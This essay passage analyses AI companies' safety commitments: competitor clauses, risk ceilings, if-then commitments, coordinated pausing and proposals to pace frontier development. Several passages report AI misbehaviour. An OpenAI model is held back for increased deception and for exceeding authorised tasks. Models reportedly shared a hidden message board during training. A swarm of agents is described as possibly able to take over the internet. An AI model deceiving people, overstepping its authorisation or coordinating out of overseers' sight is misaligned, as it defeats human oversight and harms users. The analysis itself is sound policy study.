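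This is still a prediction. Williams and colleagues report no case of a company lowering its safeguards under such a clause, but they note that the companies' own Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep". Three leading companies added these clauses to their policies in about six months, though that may reflect shared competitive pressure more than copying.

A court might also reject the excuse. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some legal systems would hold all of them liable. An AI company that installed a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim it could not have foreseen the danger. The risk of liability gives companies a reason for restraint, though nobody has tested the comparison in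 a court case about AI.

### Remedies

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer prevents one kind of spiral. If two companies both make this promise and judge each other correctly, they can't keep undercutting each other, because the less protective one isn't allowed to use the other as its excuse. But both can still lower their safeguards in response to a careless third company, and OpenAI doesn't say how much more protective it would remain. In the example with two models, a careful developer could let its failure rate rise from 5% to 25%, just below its rival's 30%, and still keep its promise, but 29 criminals would succeed instead of 25. A required margin would make the promise stronger. For example, if the developer had to fail at most half as often as its rival, its failure rate could rise only to 15%, and 27 criminals would succeed.

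Public notice lets outsiders challenge a decision, and it works best before the change, when the rival can still point out a mistake. Anthropic's risk reports come out every three to six months, so its explanation could arrive long after the decision. Google DeepMind has not committed to announcing when it has relied on a comparison with a rival. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the April update was the only version to appear without a press release. But publicly announcing that a named rival's model lacks safeguards shows criminals which model to use, so the company should first warn the rival and an outside evaluator privately.

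The evaluator could also check the facts. OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct, but a company that would save money by finding its rival careless should not be the only judge. In the example of 100 comparisons, if an evaluator with access to both companies cut the rate of false findings from 15% to 3%, the share of decisions to relax that were mistaken would fall from 40% to about 12%. The rival would have to cooperate, and the most careless companies are probably the least likely to. A company could treat a refusal as a reason to investigate further, but not as proof of weak safeguards.

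Proof and notice can't stop small, accurately measured increases in risk from slowly adding up. To prevent that, companies need a ceiling on absolute risk. In the four-company sequence, a ceiling of eight successes would have stopped D from relaxing its safeguards. But nobody currently adds up the risk across companies, and it is unclear what the other developers should do if one reckless developer broke the ceiling by itself.

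A ceiling on each company's own risk is easier to apply. If every company had promised that its filter would never fail more than 8% of the time, A's mistake about B would not have mattered, because A could not have relaxed to 9%. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a similar promise, to keep catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels", although the competitor clause weakened it. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, but it may still go ahead. It still makes a firmer promise about help with known biological and chemical weapons, saying that its protections there will stay at least as strong as they are now, whatever other companies do.

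A company with a ceiling may lose customers to a rival without one, so it would need to choose where to be strict. Ceilings make the most sense for accidents and loss of control, where a safeguard keeps most of its value even if a rival is careless. For misuse and theft, the company could consider rivals' safeguards when setting its own, but only when an equally capable model is already free to download. If a rival only hosts its model, it could strengthen the filter next month and remove the reason for relaxing, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

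## Acting alone, acting on conditions, or acting together

A developer that sets a limit on its own risk has to decide how firmly to commit to it. It can promise to stay within the limit whatever happens, to take extra precautions only if a model shows signs of danger, or to be strict only if its rivals are too.

### How each promise affects a rival

In an assurance game, a developer races out of fear that its rival will race, so if the rival unconditionally promises to be careful and the developer believes it, the developer does best by being careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer races to win, and the same promise lets it race unopposed.

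An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have a specific safeguard ready if a model reaches a specific level of danger, and to delay the model if the safeguard isn't ready. Companies make such promises fairly readily because they give up little until the danger appears. For the same reason, rivals learn little from a promise until the company has to keep it. The promise also gives the developer a reason to overlook the danger, since finding it could delay the model.

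A promise that depends on others joining can remove the fear of moving first. In the earlier example of five developers, an extra month of testing set the tester back 10 units and spared all five developers 4 units each, so a developer that tested alone lost 6. Suppose they draw up an agreement that takes effect only when all five have signed. A developer that signs first loses nothing if the others refuse, because it doesn't have to test. If they all sign and keep their word, it gains 10. So signing is never the worse choice, even for a developer that doubts the others will sign.

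The agreement could also take effect with fewer signatures:

| Signatures needed | Gain for each signer, if exactly that many sign | Gain for each developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Nobody is outside |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |

If the agreement needs only four of the five companies to sign, no single company can block it, but each would rather be the one that stays out. Requiring all five signatures prevents free-riding but lets any one company block the agreement. The 1996 treaty against nuclear test explosions has never taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several have not ratified.

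Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either. A developer that secretly skipped its month while the other four tested would gain 16 instead of 10. If the others had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed 12 to deter it.

### If-then commitments from 2023 to 2026

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop safety frameworks built from if-then commitments. Anthropic described its framework as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards didn't, although the promise was conditional because it had an exception in case competitors were reckless.

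The policy did change what Anthropic built. Karnofsky credits it with much of the company's resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. Filters against these jailbreaks had to run on every production system, including those of partners that sold the models, and customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests. Because the company had published its goal, staff in many departments had to prioritize the work. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. He is also not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and advised on the policy.

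On 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised unconditionally to keep at least its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. If a model could commit serious sabotage, Anthropic would describe the model's abilities and how it monitored them. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also published a roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments".

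Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reversed Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned for strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. Under the new one, it plans for weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

### Karnofsky's reasons

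Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of these policies. He wanted them to push companies into preparing safeguards and to give governments tested rules to adopt. By early 2026 he saw little political interest in rules strict enough to keep the risk low.

The next set of safeguards was also out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next danger thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have required protection against government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore had a reason to argue that a model was below the threshold. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

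It had also proved hard to tell whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk of its model helping with weapons was high. A company that paused on such uncertain evidence would struggle to persuade others to pause.

Karnofsky thought that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and hire. He compares a leading developer to a player who is ahead and can therefore credibly offer a draw. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in future, but doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions in advance.

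### The dispute over the dropped promise

One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company, like the ropes that kept Odysseus from steering towards the Sirens. Another said people had chosen jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, and that his own writing had always allowed for exceptions. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

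Critics also argued that a cautious developer stops being cautious once it speeds up to match a reckless one, and that a company has little authority to recommend safeguards it won't adopt itself. Karnofsky answered that no company was going to pause alone for long, and that regulators might as well know it. One critic questioned his pessimism about regulation by pointing to the European Union's code of practice, which tells developers to proceed only if they determine that a model's risks are acceptable. But developers make that judgement themselves, so the code may restrain them less than it appears to.

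Williams and Freund compare three choices Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause when necessary, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic's admission that it would not have kept its promise is an improvement, but it doesn't excuse letting people rely on the promise. Anthropic could always rewrite its policy, so the promise was only as strong as the harm the company would suffer by breaking it. That harm seems to have been modest, since investors valued the company at about $1.2 trillion nine months later.

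Anthropic faced criticism over the decision shortly before it sold shares to the public. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped promise. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

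Some signers want AI to develop faster, so not all of them support a binding pause. Other companies may also wrongly conclude from the episode that they should avoid promising to pause, because a developer that had never made that promise would have given the organisers one less thing to cite.

### Coordinated pausing

An if-then commitment can also cover several developers at once, as in the coordinated pausing scheme whose legal risks Felstead assessed. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed the scheme in 2023. It has five steps:

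1. Developers or outside testers check the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and take the same steps with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, possibly with outside help.
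5. The companies resume work when they meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold for stopping.

If a competitor failing its tests would halt a developer's own work, the developer gains by sharing safety research that helps the competitor pass.

The four versions that Alaga and Schuett describe can fail for practical as well as legal reasons:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Where it could fail |
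|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after they publish test results | A company can choose easy tests or keep quiet, and public attention fades |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | A company may prefer to pay the penalty, and the contract may break competition law |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models and decides when work stops and resumes | Companies may refuse to give one auditor so much power, and a careless auditor could make dangerous tests riskier |
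| Legal requirement | A regulator that can investigate and impose fines | The law may come too late, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, with a legal requirement to come later. In 2023 they saw only one organisation that could do the job, now called METR. METR has since examined several developers' work, but it is far from having the power to stop that work.

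Every version needs a definition of failure, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. Suppose five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each model has a 2% chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm each year is then 33%, and each false alarm would interrupt work at all five companies. A more lenient test would cause fewer interruptions but pass dangerous models more often. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but they could agree on this without agreeing on what "sufficiently" means.

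Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, or a trailing one might do so to catch up. Developers that keep improving their methods on small models during a pause could make a sudden leap when it ends. A developer also cannot restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, so members would have to stop releasing their most capable models openly.

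### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model without waiting for anyone else. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

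If the model would have added 5% to OpenAI's annualized revenue of roughly $70 billion, each month without it cost about $290 million in revenue. The delay was short because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But that month OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is better evidence of caution than a signature on a statement, but the company may have had other reasons. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. If 80% of careful companies and 40% of careless ones would have held the model back, a rival's trust in OpenAI should rise from 0.5 to 0.67, just enough to reach the threshold in the assurance game.

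There is hardly any evidence that rivals responded. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Later that month it announced a delay to its next model, but this was part of a plan Amodei had begun to set out before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. A delay this short is very weak evidence of how competitors would react to a long one.

### The campaign for joint pacing

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules in place of the disclosure laws that Anthropic had supported until then. Outside testers would examine powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release, much as an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

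The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had also discussed the "need" to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might have to come before an international deal.

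Alarm grew as details of the Hugging Face incident emerged. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's models had access to what was effectively a shared message board during months of training. OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in.

In September, Amodei gave this incident and the growing role of AI in AI research as the two reasons to slow down. He thought a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research now could greatly reduce the risk.

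Each of his three steps requires more cooperation than the last. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in backing the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, took the replies as a sign that the call was gaining support. But two weeks later the same companies joined the White House accord, which Basu summarised as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

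On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and broader pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic began with a voluntary 14-day wait. According to Parekh, it also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

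Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while the waits proposed for the law would total 360 to 540 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause on its own as soon as possible, show China that it is serious and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

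### Statements and actions

By early December, the companies' actions were much more modest than their leaders' statements:

| Company | Statement of support | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei called for a slower pace and a law to enforce it | Began working with embedded evaluators, adopted the 14-day wait and postponed pretraining by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Altman spoke of the need to slow down and welcomed Amodei's September plan | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra and agreed to outside assessments with limited access |
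| Google | Hassabis backed the September call | Helped to plan a standards authority, which had not launched |
| SpaceX | Musk responded favourably to the September plan | Joined the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed |

Only Anthropic's 14-day wait and its pretraining delay were aimed directly at slowing the development of more capable models. OpenAI held back a finished model, which protects users but may not slow the research behind the next one. Rivals can't see whether Anthropic is keeping its promise to wait, because the wait applies to work inside the company. Embedded evaluators could check, if they can see which models the researchers use.

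Investors did not seem to see Anthropic's restraint as a serious sacrifice. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but a step that raises a company's share price is weak evidence that the company is willing to lose money for safety.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October, Sacks objected to a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. *AI leaders beg* reports that after Amodei's November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping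 rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

Sacks has a point about the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers smaller companies every year. Congress could fix this by raising the number regularly or, as California does, by exempting companies with low revenue.

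The broader charge is harder to settle. Anthropic would benefit from a law that slowed its closest competitors, and Karpf distrusted Amodei's September proposal partly because Anthropic was ahead. Karnofsky's comparison with a draw counts against the charge, since a leader that offers to slow down has more to lose than a laggard. Some of Amodei's terms would also burden Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits.

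### When each commitment is the better choice

A developer should act alone when a safeguard provides most of its benefit regardless of what rivals do, as with protection against accidents. Acting alone carries little legal risk, as an article in Lawfare notes. A step with larger losses can be worth taking alone if rivals are likely to copy it. In the five-developer example, a company that tests alone loses 6 units and regains 4 for each rival that follows, so it breaks even on average if each of the four rivals has about a 38% chance of following. If a close competitor would use the month to take the lead, the company needs a larger lead or should choose a smaller step.

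An if-then commitment is better when tests can reliably recognise the danger and the developer can build the required safeguard in a reasonable time. OpenAI's standards for GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have met both conditions. Anthropic's old promise of security against governments did not meet the second, and its long uncertainty about weapons risk shows how hard the first can be to meet. Someone outside the company should judge whether the danger has appeared, because the company loses money if it has.

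Long slowdowns call for commitments that depend on others joining, because one company can't sustain a long slowdown alone and a single developer determined to race could undo much of the benefit. These commitments are most practical when there are few parties and compliance can be checked reliably, and a law may be necessary to make them legal and enforceable. The agreement should require participation only from companies whose absence would defeat its purpose, so that a minor developer can't block it.

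A developer can also combine these forms. Anthropic could keep its 14-day wait whatever happens and promise to extend it to 60 days once a law requires OpenAI and Google to wait as long. The short wait would let evaluators test whether they can verify such a promise, and the condition would keep Anthropic from giving its rivals another 46 days with every new model.
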